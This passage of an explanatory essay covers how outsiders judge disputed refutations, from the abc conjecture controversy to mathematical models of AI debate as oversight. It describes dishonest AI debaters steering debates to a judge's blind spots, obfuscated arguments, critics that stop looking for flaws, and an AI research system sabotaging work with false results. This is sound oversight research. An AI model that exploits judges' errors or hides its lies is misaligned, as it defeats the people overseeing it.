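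Saying "nobody has refuted this" can shift the burden of proof from the poster, who made the claim about the cameras and would ordinarily have to support it, to critics, who would have to disprove it. The councillor's response to an inconclusive thread also depends on her default. If the town buys cameras only on good evidence that they work, the thread is a reason not to buy any. If it removes existing cameras only on good evidence that they fail, the thread is a reason to keep them. In both cases she can act sensibly without knowing whether cameras cut injuries.

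### Hearing that someone has refuted a claim

In *Debunked and Well-Refuted* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander complained about a common way of claiming that a finding has been rebutted. He began with an article announcing that a US Justice Department report had debunked the statistic that one in five women at college is sexually assaulted. But surveys using different methods had long given very different figures, and researchers disagreed about which methods were better. Readers who saw only the word "debunked" would think the dispute was over, when one side had merely restated its position.

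Hearing that a study has been "debunked" may be only weak evidence that it is wrong. Suppose that, on a politically contested subject, opponents call 90% of wrong studies and 60% of correct ones "debunked". The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so hearing the word raises the probability that a study is wrong from 50% to only 60%. If opponents use the word for every study they dislike, whether or not it is correct, it provides no evidence. The same applies when defenders announce that they have answered their critics.

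A reader can do better by finding out what the supposed refutation consists of. People use the word "refutation" for an arithmetic error that the original researchers have admitted, a second study that reached a different result, or a columnist's angry article. An outsider can often tell these apart without much technical knowledge, but can't always judge whether the second study is any good.

Reading further may not help. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (first posted in 2013), Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes. Velikovsky's case seemed obviously right. Then a rebuttal seemed so obviously right that Alexander felt foolish, until he read Velikovsky's reply. This went on for several rounds. It ended when he read other unorthodox historians and found them all convincing, even though their theories contradicted one another.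 He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history.

Alexander argued in Bayesian terms that if false arguments in a field sound as convincing to someone as true ones, then convincingness has a likelihood ratio of 1 for that person, who should ignore it and keep their prior belief. On ancient history, he chose to believe the professors. He didn't recommend this to everybody, and was glad that some people still take strange arguments seriously, because a society where nobody did would stop correcting itself.

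This is reasonable advice for the councillor, up to a point. If she follows it, neither a fluent poster nor a sound objection will sway her, so it works only if the belief she falls back on is a good one. If she falls back on what experts think, she needs to know which experts to trust.

### Choosing which experts to trust

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines a novice who hears two experts disagree and cannot assess their reasons directly. The novice might still consider how each expert performs in argument, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified third parties think of the two, what interests or biases they have, and how often each has been right before.

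Performance in argument is the least secure of these. Goldman thinks it can be some evidence of greater expertise when a novice sees one expert answer every objection while the other falls silent, but he admits that quick, smooth answers may come from practice in speaking. The novice is also only counting replies, so a reply that merely claims to answer an objection counts as much as one that does. Persuasion experiments can test this weakness.

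Another expert's agreement adds evidence for a claim only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, whether or not it is true. The agreement of a thousand such followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Each person has to use some judgement of their own, though they don't have to be completely independent.

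Novices can judge track records more easily than rebuttals, because anyone can later check some claims that only experts can assess today. Goldman gives the example of an eclipse predicted for a particular place and date in 2130. Few people can check the calculation now, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. A novice who has watched many such predictions come true has good reason to trust the astronomer who made them on other matters. Track records are less useful in fields whose claims outsiders can never check.

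Goldman concluded that novices face a hard but not always hopeless problem. Incentives and track records would probably help the councillor if a camera manufacturer had paid for the analysis, or if the poster's earlier predictions about road safety had failed. They help much less when both experts are distinguished and disagree about a single technical step.

### The abc conjecture

Mathematicians have argued since 2012 over whether Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University proved the abc conjecture. Mathematics should be the easiest subject in which to settle whether a reply to criticism works, since every step of a proof is on paper.

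The conjecture concerns positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that share no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. Let *d* be the product of the distinct primes that divide at least one of them. The conjecture, as stated in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil, 2012), is that for every number ε greater than zero, only finitely many such triples have *c* larger than *d*^(1+ε). For example, 3 + 125 = 128 is one of these triples for ε = 0.4, because *d* is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, and 30^1.4 is about 117.

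Mochizuki derived this in four papers from his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). The papers were long and full of new terms, and they depended on a large body of his earlier work. According to Project LANA (2026), an international team formed to examine the proof, many outside experts could not tell where the key points lay or what they needed to check. O'Neil held that an argument is not yet a proof if it has convinced only its author, and that other mathematicians have no duty to work it out for themselves.

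In March 2018 the German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the theory with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They then reported a serious defect in the third paper, in the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. The corollary supplies the inequality needed for the abc conjecture. Scholze and Stix thought that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy".

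The disputed passage is meant to calculate one quantity in two ways. The direct calculation gives a number, and a much longer procedure gives a range with an upper limit. If both measure the same quantity, the number must lie within the range, and the inequality follows. Similarly, if someone weighs a parcel, sends it through a long series of depots, and hears at the end that it weighs at most five kilograms, that limit applies to the original parcel only if nobody swapped it on the way.

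Scholze and Stix drew a diagram of the quantities involved and showed that one of its two routes leaves the scale unchanged, while the other multiplies it by an average of square numbers. For the first five squares, for example, that average is 11. Correcting the mismatch would loosen the inequality too much for it to prove the conjecture.

Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had simplified the theory illegitimately by treating objects as identical when it has to keep them apart. *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof*, a blog post by Peter Woit of Columbia University, quotes Mochizuki accusing the pair of "profound ignorance of the elementary theory of heights". Scholze did not accept the reply. A reader's comment on another Woit post, *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, quotes Scholze writing in 2020 that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work".

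In Dung's terms, each side attacked the other's argument, so an outsider following the cautious procedure would accept neither argument. The closing rule of pragma-dialectics also gave no result, because nobody withdrew anything.

The dispute continued after *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, the journal of Mochizuki's own institute, accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. Critics replied that the published version still contained the gap. When the papers came out, Mochizuki posted a 65-page response to criticism. According to *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, the response never names Scholze or Stix and calls their position "the redundant copies school".

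In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper demonstrating an essential defect in the theory. The prize gives critics a reason to look for one, which should raise *a* in the detection-rate formula. But to win, they must prove that the theory fails. A proof is incomplete if its author has left out a necessary step, even if nobody can show that the step is impossible. An unclaimed prize would therefore be weak evidence that the proof is complete.

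### What the abc dispute gives an outsider to go on

Goldman's kinds of evidence do not clearly favor either side. Scholze received the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2018. Mochizuki became known in the 1990s for proving an important conjecture about the geometry of curves. Both have excellent track records, and qualified judges had endorsed both.

Counting supporters is also awkward, because each camp may contain some of Goldman's followers. Many people who accept the proof learned the theory from Mochizuki or his colleagues, and many who reject it have probably relied on Scholze and Stix without studying the papers. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) describes a vicious cycle in which mathematicians won't study the theory seriously until they are confident that it is correct, and can't gain that confidence without studying it. Experts on the other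 side have lost interest too. In *Various and Sundry*, Woit (2026) recalls that the specialists he used to consult told him long ago that further engagement was a waste of time. A lack of new objections or defences therefore doesn't show which side is right.

Project LANA has produced more useful evidence. In 2023 it began preparing to check the theory in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. Its five core members include Hoshi, who took part in the 2018 discussions on Mochizuki's side, and the project acknowledges financial support from Kawakami. An outsider might expect such a team to be sympathetic to Mochizuki, which makes any doubts it reports stronger evidence.

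In its interim report of July 2026, Project LANA finds fault with both sides. LANA agrees that the diagram Scholze and Stix drew is inconsistent, and according to a passage that a reader quotes under Woit's post, Mochizuki had observed this himself. The dispute is over whether Mochizuki's proof depends on the diagram. As LANA understands it, the proof compares two quantities on the same side of the link between his mathematical settings, whereas the diagram compares quantities across that link. The inconsistency therefore "does not, by itself, establish a defect in the intended proof strategy".

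But the team could not complete the proof either. It reduced the disputed passage to a single equation, which holds if the direct calculation and the long procedure match in the required way. The team believes the abc conjecture would follow from this equation, but has not proved the equation. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the official summary, says that the original papers do not clearly explain why the two calculations are equivalent. The team is suspending judgement on whether it has found a real gap or has not understood the theory deeply enough.

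Scholze and Stix thus made two objections. The first is that the step cannot work, and on LANA's reading, Mochizuki has an answer to their argument for this. The second is that nobody has shown that the step does work, and LANA has found no satisfactory answer to that. The second objection is enough to make a proof incomplete, because the person who claims to have a proof must show that each step works. A reader who treats the two objections as one could wrongly conclude that Mochizuki's reply answered both.

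Woit, who calls his own opinion non-expert, thinks the report leaves matters where they stood in 2018. He takes it to confirm a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix identified one, and says they never claimed to have proved that no repair was possible. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) thinks Scholze and Stix were right that Mochizuki had not established the existence of many different versions of a certain structure, but wrong to conclude that such versions cannot exist. Joshi says his own work supplies them, though other mathematicians have criticised attempts to reformulate the theory.

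These accounts differ on whether the proof can be repaired, but none gives an outsider much reason to think the published papers contain a complete proof. The right presumption, in Walton's sense, seems to be that those papers do not prove the abc conjecture.

### Handing the question to a computer

Lean could spare outsiders from having to choose between experts, since a computer would do the checking. Mochizuki is also writing Lean code, mainly, he says, to communicate a logical structure that he considers rather simple. In April 2026 he reported that the code had recorded the logic of the final portion "in a nonnegatable fashion", but that it was still skeletal and not ready for public release. Project LANA examined code from his side, found that it still contained many "black boxes", parts that are assumed without proof, and judged that the code had not resolved the difficulty. A computer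 can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions even when one of those assumptions contains the disputed step.

Even complete code needs some human attention. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, calls a check in Lean an important signal but advises people to run certain tests first if an AI system wrote the code. For instance, someone has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the same as the one in the paper. That is usually far less work than following the whole proof.

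On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture and many other results, with heavy use of the company's AI model Claude. Haberler's *Anthropic matematikçisi Levent Alpöge, Claude'la abc sanısını çözdüklerini iddia etti* (2026) reports that he shared 41 Lean files. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), these contain only the statements of the theorems. The word "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a statement without proof, appears in place of each proof. Alpöge said the proofs would be out soon.

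Alpöge does well on Goldman's test of track records. Less than three weeks earlier, he had unveiled a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also built with Claude, and the teams behind Lean certified it the next day. That is a good reason to expect a proof of the abc conjecture too. The absence of a refutation is not further evidence, because critics have no proof to examine yet. If the new proof is correct, it will establish the conjecture without showing whether Mochizuki's argument works, so the equation that LANA isolated will still need its own proof.

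## What mathematical models of debate guarantee, and what they assume

Economists studied a version of the councillor's problem long before AI debate existed. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when someone who gets all her facts from biased sources will still make the same decision she would have made with full information.

Suppose that a camera manufacturer and a motorists' group both hold the complete crash records. Each may withhold anything, but whatever it reports must be true, either because the councillor can check it or because the penalty for a false report is too high. If the manufacturer reports only the streets where injuries fell, the motorists' group gains by reporting the others. Milgrom and Roberts showed that such rivalry leads the councillor to the decision she would make with full information, provided that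 whenever she is heading for a different one, some informed party would prefer the fully informed decision. This holds even if she takes every report at face value and never wonders why someone kept quiet.

With only one source, she needs to be more suspicious. A buyer who hears nothing about a used car's mileage should assume it is high. If all buyers do this, every seller except the one whose car has the highest mileage gains by disclosing it.

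Both results depend on the rule that reports may be selective but not false. The claim "The appendix answers both points" breaks that rule, because the councillor can't check it. If the motorists' group denies it, she has two contradictory statements and no more information than before. Rivalry brings out facts that one side would rather hide, but it doesn't help her judge whether one fact answers another.

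A ban on lying may not stop debaters from misleading the judge. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model a simple game in which debaters take turns revealing true facts and the judge updates her beliefs after each one. They propose rating a debate format by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. Debaters in this game can still have an incentive to confuse the judge or to stall. A debate limited to ten facts can easily mislead her about a question that depends on a hundred.

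### How a dispute narrows to one step

The main theorem in *AI safety via debate* concerns questions with far more than a hundred relevant facts. It replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, the judge can answer only questions that it can solve within that time. If an AI system gives it a solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. Letting a critic reply allows the judge to settle more questions, and so does each further exchange. If the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power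 of the problem's length. They include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

The paper illustrates the method with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

1. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. She says four from 0 to 7, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false.
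2. Bob challenges the second figure. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15.
3. Bob challenges the two. Alice says that one is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or 15.
4. Bob challenges the last pair, and Alice has to name the prime. She names 15.
5. The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

The judge only added small numbers and checked whether one of them was prime. If Alice's total is false, at least one of the totals she gives for the two halves must also be false, so Bob can always challenge a false figure. When her total is true, she can give true figures at every stage, which leaves Bob with nothing to attack. Doubling the range adds only one exchange, so a dispute about all the numbers below 2^100, of which there are about 10^30, takes a hundred exchanges.

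Now suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime, a mistake many people would make (it is 7 × 13). Alice can overstate the number of primes by one in any range that includes 91, and each time the range is split, she can put the extra prime in the half that contains 91. The debate then ends at 91, the one number the judge gets wrong. Bob loses even though he plays perfectly and the judge is right about every other number. Narrowing the debate to one number saves the judge a lot of work, but it also lets Alice choose which of the judge's beliefs decides the outcome.

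Bob's mistakes matter just as much, because once he challenges a true half, Alice is defending a true statement and will win. If he picks correctly 99% of the time, he gets through a hundred exchanges without a mistake only about 37% of the time. To pick correctly, he has to know how many primes each half contains. The best counting method the paper cites would take on the order of 10^15 steps for this range.

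The theorem avoids that difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei knew that real systems would only approximate this. They hoped that debaters playing nearly as well as possible would also be honest, but called the hope "far from a solid argument". They also described a cycle that might occur in training, in which both debaters learn to be honest and get out of practice at catching lies, so lying becomes a winning strategy again for a while.

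### How little the judge has to read

A human judge's time is limited, so it matters how much of a debate she has to look at. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits (zeros and ones) she must inspect to reach the right verdict. They prove that for problems debate can decide efficiently, a number of bits proportional to log *n* is enough, where *n* is the length of the question. They also prove that she needs at least about log *n* bits if the answer depends on every part of the question.

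The technique behind the result is *cross-examination*. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob names one step whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge checks only that step. If the computation has about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the step and three more for its two inputs and the output Alice claimed.

The judge reads so little because Bob has read the whole computation. If he points to a sound step, Alice wins no matter how many errors the other steps contain. The verdict also depends on a single check, so a judge who gets one check in fifty wrong at random will misjudge about one contested debate in fifty. If Alice can predict which checks the judge gets wrong, she can build her computation around one of them and win far more often.

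### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a problem that had come up in debates between people. An *obfuscated argument* has a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate.

Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that it is not prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides all its possible factors, up to its square root, into 1,000 blocks and claims separately for each block that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. Bob knows there is a false one, but neither he nor Alice can tell which it is.

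Bob can only guess, so 999 times in 1,000 he will challenge a true statement, the judge will find that it is true, and Alice will win. In the detection-rate formula, *d* is 0.001, so surviving Bob's criticism is almost no evidence for Alice's claim.

In this example the judge could run the quick test herself, but most subjects have no such test. She can't rule against a long argument just because the critic says it must contain a flaw, since he could say the same about an honest argument with 1,000 true steps. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as a major obstacle that left the original promise of debate in doubt. The PSPACE theorem still holds, but it assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and would therefore find the factor.

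### Debaters with limited computing power

One repair is to limit debate to questions that an honest debater can argue with a feasible amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras objected in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the honest debater in the original framework might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. In their protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many.

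They do this by restricting the questions to those that a person could in principle settle by following a written procedure of manageable length and consulting human judgement as needed. Alice writes out the whole run of the procedure. Bob is able to repeat it, so he can find any false step, and the judge checks the step he names. The theorem does not cover the 1,000 blocks because neither debater has the resources to search them.

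The protocols also allow human judgements to vary at random, provided a small shift in how the judge tends to answer shifts the final result only in proportion. A judge who consistently misjudges the step that Bob names will still give the wrong verdict. Even a good judge will give the wrong verdict if Bob repeats the run carelessly and misses the false step.

Many questions people want to ask AI systems have no such written procedure. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to cover more of these questions by no longer requiring Bob to locate the flaw. In their protocol, Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Researchers have since tried to train language models to follow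 this protocol.

For the 1,000 blocks, Bob can give each statement a probability of 99.9%. Alice would gain by picking a statement whose probability is badly wrong. Only the false statement has a badly wrong probability, and she doesn't know which one it is, so her ignorance of the flaw now protects Bob instead of her.

The guarantee requires *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the probability of the main conclusion much. The example with 1,000 blocks fails this condition. If every statement is certain, so is the conclusion, but if each has an independent 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has only about a 37% chance. To tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one, someone would have to estimate each probability to within a tenth of a percentage point. The protocol therefore gives no guarantee for long arguments in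 which every step is essential. It suits claims that rest on many pieces of evidence and would still hold if any few of them were wrong.

Li and colleagues point out two further weaknesses in the prover-estimator guarantee. It holds on average over a range of questions, so trained debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. It also ensures only that, for each dishonest strategy Alice might choose, Bob has some strategy that beats it. Bob's winning strategy may depend on hers in complicated ways, so a Bob trained against an earlier version of Alice may not beat a later one.

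### Random inspection

Li and colleagues (2026) replace Bob's estimates with random checks. In their example, an AI research assistant defends a statistical assumption, and everyone has agreed to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the assumption is unjustified, at most half of the papers are correct and support it, so she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. These are all among the two-thirds she counted in her favour, so when Bob checks one paper from that two-thirds at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie.

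If Alice had said that 50 of 99 papers supported her, one misdescribed paper could overturn the conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol forbids such arguments by making Alice lose if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to individual errors.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, defined for any agreed rule that combines smaller claims into a larger one. Bob's chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/ρ. ρ is 4 for the two-thirds majority and 1,000 for the 1,000 blocks, where one error is enough to invalidate the conclusion.

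The debate repeats this step on the claim Bob picks until, at depth *d*, the judge can decide the claim directly. Bob's chance of arriving at a false claim is then at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so 293 runs give him a 99% chance of catching Alice at least once. Without the debate, if each claim divides into 99 smaller ones, the judge would face about 970,000 claims at the lowest level.

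This protocol requires much less of the critic than the earlier ones. Bob only has to sample with the right probabilities, without knowing where the flaw is or guessing Alice's strategy. Honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning it is their best choice whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers each individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. A substantially better one would have to use some knowledge of how people arrive at their answers.

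The theorem assumes that the judge's answers are correct. Over many runs, even a low error rate can make an honest debater lose. Suppose Alice is honest, but the judge wrongly rejects a true claim 1% of the time, at random. If a single rejection in 293 runs is enough for Alice to lose, she will lose about 95% of the time. Requiring several rejections would protect her, but Bob would then need more runs to catch a liar.

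The agreed rule can also be wrong. If journals in some field seldom publish negative results, most correct published papers may support a false assumption. The protocol would then confirm that assumption without either debater lying.

### Learning from verdicts

The models so far assume that the debaters know how the judge decides. A system in training has to learn this from her verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* models this process as a series of rounds. In each round, the proposer suggests an answer, the two sides argue, and both hear the verdict but never the correct answer. The paper counts how often the suggested answer is wrong.

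One of its examples shows how a weak critic can make debate fail. The debaters argue over a single question with two possible answers, and the proposer can use either of two arguments. The judge picks the right answer if the proposer uses the sound argument, whatever the critic replies, but if the proposer uses the weak one, she picks whichever answer the critic's reply favours. The debaters don't know which answer is right or which argument is sound. The proposer keeps the same answer and argument until they lose.

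The proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument a quarter of the time. If the critic's reply happens to favour that answer, the judge approves it and the proposer repeats it in every later round. A critic that tries only to limit its worst-case losses has no incentive to do better, because it loses every round anyway against a right answer and a sound argument. If training penalises the critic only for losing rounds it could have won, it can do best by always attacking, and the expected number of wrong answers then falls from at least a quarter of all rounds to at most 1.5 in total.

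A single misjudged debate can also lead to many wrong answers. Let *d* now stand for the number of wrong answers that the best possible learner gives when the judge is always right. The paper constructs cases in which *k* misjudged rounds lead to wrong answers on the order of *k* × *d*. With *d* = 10, five misjudged rounds can lead to about 50 wrong answers, up to a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, where somebody tells the learner the right answer after each round and is occasionally mistaken, the number of wrong answers grows roughly in step with the number of mistaken corrections. Learners in a debate aren't told the right answers, so they can't use them to check the verdicts.

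*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* also describes a case in which opposing debaters get half of all answers wrong, while debaters who cooperate to learn what the judge thinks make at most one mistake. Cooperation may work well if the judge is reliable, but if she has systematic errors, the debaters would presumably learn those too, and nobody would be trying to expose them. The cases are artificial, so they show what can happen in training but not how often it does.

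### Judges who make the same mistake every time

Repetition or extra judges can average out a judge's random errors, but systematic errors, such as believing that 91 is prime, are harder to deal with. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute, explains why the theorems about debate don't help with them. The theorems start from an imaginary procedure in which a person answers every question that could bear on the problem, which would take far too much work to carry out. Debate is a way to find the answer this procedure would give with much less work. If the person's errors would lead the full procedure to a bad answer, debate will reach the same bad answer.

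The post proposes a rule for a judge who is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Bob may overrule any of the judge's answers, up to that share. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would still hold no matter which share ε of the judge's answers were wrong.

There are 168 primes below 1,000. Let ε be 1%, so that Bob may overrule the judge on ten numbers. If Alice claims 169 and steers the dispute to 91, Bob overrules the judge and wins. But if she truthfully claims 168, Bob can declare that a real prime is composite, and she still loses. She is safe if she claims only that there are more than 150, because ten false answers can lower the count only to 158. As in the protocols that require stability, this protection limits Alice to defending conclusions with some margin for error.

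The rule depends on what "a small share of questions" means. A judge may be right on 99% of the questions people normally ask, but debaters trained to win may bring her questions almost entirely from the other 1%. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that she is mostly right about those. In the discussion under the post, one reader objected that a hard question might depend on very few of the judge's answers, all of which Bob could overrule. Another asked how to measure ε on questions with no known answers. The reply was that a larger and more expert team can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Failing that, developers might raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little, but this would not show that the resulting ε is safe.

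In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), a talk on his work at the same institute, the cognitive scientist Konstantinos Voudouris also argued that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots. As a partial remedy, he proposed having a jury judge each debate. Juries, like groups of critics, help when their members' errors are relatively independent. If each of eleven jurors independently has an 80% chance of being right, a majority vote is correct about 99% of the time. But Voudouris warned that when jurors share a bias, a jury can amplify the error. Suppose the debaters have steered the dispute to 91, and each juror has only a 40% chance of noticing that it isn't prime. A majority of eleven will then be correct only about 25% of the time, compared with 40% for a single juror.

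*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for the effect of shared errors. If each of *K* judges is wrong with probability *e*, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is *c*, the variance of the proportion who are wrong is

*e*(1 − *e*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*c*] / *K*.

With *c* = 0.5, eleven judges give about as steady a result as two independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used a related mathematical model to predict the accuracy of juries of copies of one AI model. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine percentage points, and allowing for correlation cut the error to less than one point. For one small model, going from one juror to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

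A low average correlation doesn't solve the problem if debaters can seek out the questions on which it is high. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) tested several kinds of jury in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They stress that a jury must withstand the worst claims that adversarial debaters can lead it to. They leave open how to weigh jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should confer, and whether to mix people with AI systems.

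### What a safety case has to assume

A developer who wanted to rely on debate would have to defend all these assumptions together. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what such a defence might look like. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. They rest the case on four claims:

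- Training has made the system good at debate.
- A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- The system will not become much less honest once it is in use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

The theorems bear mainly on the second claim. Buhl and colleagues leave several research problems open, and a post under the same title lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things the argument still needs. The newer protocols partly solve the obfuscation problem, for claims that don't depend on every detail, but they all assume good human input. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), argue that researchers have barely examined the human judgements that AI training depends on, and they list biased judgement and limited expertise among the bottlenecks.

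The claim that training has made the system good at debate depends on what the post calls *exploration guarantees*. Training can reward only what a system tries. If a critic never tries the objection that would expose a certain kind of lie, whether by accident or on purpose, training can't teach it to use that objection. A proposer's high win rate is poor evidence that the system debates well, since a proposer also wins often against a critic that has stopped looking for flaws.

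The sketch's claim about honesty in use relies on *online training*, in which the system continues to be trained on its work after deployment. This corrects dishonesty only after some of it has occurred, so the argument applies to low-stakes settings, where no single error is disastrous. A company can probably survive a few false results among thousands of experiments, but not one false assurance that a dangerous system is safe to release. The protocol of Li and colleagues would in theory partly address this limitation because its guarantee covers every individual question, but only if the judge is right about the claims that reach her.

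## How long errors have lasted under public scrutiny

The theorems about debate assume that the critic can find a flaw, or at least sample for it, and that the judge is mostly right. For some kinds of public criticism, people have gathered figures on how often these assumptions hold by counting the errors that reviewers missed and working out how long flaws remained in public code. Few of these records cover every step from a critic looking at a claim to an audience recognising the flaw. Most cover one or two steps, so a bad result may come from a failure to look, find, publish or recognise.

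### Planted errors in peer review

The best figures on how often critics find errors come from the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 of its reviewers the same three test papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors inserted. On average the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Because the reviewers were all asked to criticise the papers, these figures come close to isolating *d*, the chance that a critic who looks will find a given flaw.

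Some reviewers in the study received face-to-face training, some received a self-taught package, and a control group received neither. The training had little effect. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, pooled ten studies covering 722 reviewers and 491 manuscripts and concluded that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

Some errors were much easier to find than others. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers were worse at noticing problems with the study's context. A second or third reviewer would often miss the harder errors too.

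A paper with nine major errors is also easy to reject, since a reviewer needs to find only one. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of catching each error, independently, they would miss all nine about 5% of the time, but would miss the only major error in an otherwise sound paper 71% of the time. Peer review may therefore be fairly good at stopping terrible papers and still let through many that contain one serious mistake.

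Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on papers that leading AI conferences and journals had accepted. It looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated tables. It flagged an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Human experts examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. If that rate holds for the rest, the 2025 papers had an average of nearly five real mistakes each, not counting any that the checker missed. The result shows that a critic can find many mistakes in accepted papers when rereading them costs almost nothing, though most of the mistakes were minor and don't imply that most of the papers reached wrong conclusions.

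### Getting a criticism published

Editors ask peer reviewers for criticism, but someone who finds a flaw after publication has to persuade a journal to print theirs. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) examined the rules at 330 journals, the 15 top-ranked in each of 22 disciplines, and found that 123 offered no way to submit a critique. In mathematics, only 2 of the 15 journals offered one.

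Journals that accepted critiques often restricted their length and timing. The *New England Journal of Medicine* took letters of up to 175 words within three weeks of publication, and *The Lancet* allowed 250 words and two weeks. A researcher who needed two months to obtain and reanalyse the data would have missed both deadlines. Some journals also ran web comments with looser limits.

Hardwicke and colleagues then drew a random sample of 2,066 research articles published in 2018 in journals that accepted critiques. In 2021 they checked each article's web page for a link to a critique and found at least one for 39 articles, or 1.9%. Clinical medicine accounted for 19 of the 39, and 15 of the 22 disciplines had none.

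This figure depends on whether critics looked for flaws, found them and published what they found. The other 98% of articles may have had no serious flaws or no careful readers, or their critics may have written letters that the journals rejected. Some journals may also have failed to link critiques to the articles they criticised. In a second count, which didn't depend on links, 5.6% of the sampled articles were critiques of other work. Neither count includes criticism on social media or independent comment sites.

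Even so, such a low rate limits what a reader can infer from the absence of a critique. Suppose one article in five contains a serious error and every linked critique exposes such an error. A reader who finds no critique linked to an article should then lower the probability of a serious error from 20% to about 18.5%.

Half of the 58 critiques that Hardwicke and colleagues found were behind a paywall. In seven cases, anyone could read the original article but only subscribers could read the criticism.

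A count of published critiques leaves out the letters that journals rejected. *COMPare*, a 2019 study of misreported clinical trials, could count these because the letters were its own. Trial researchers are supposed to specify in advance which outcomes they will measure. If they switch outcomes after seeing the data, they can report the ones that came out well. The study checked the published outcomes against the specified ones, found 58 misreported trials, and reported them in letters to the journals.

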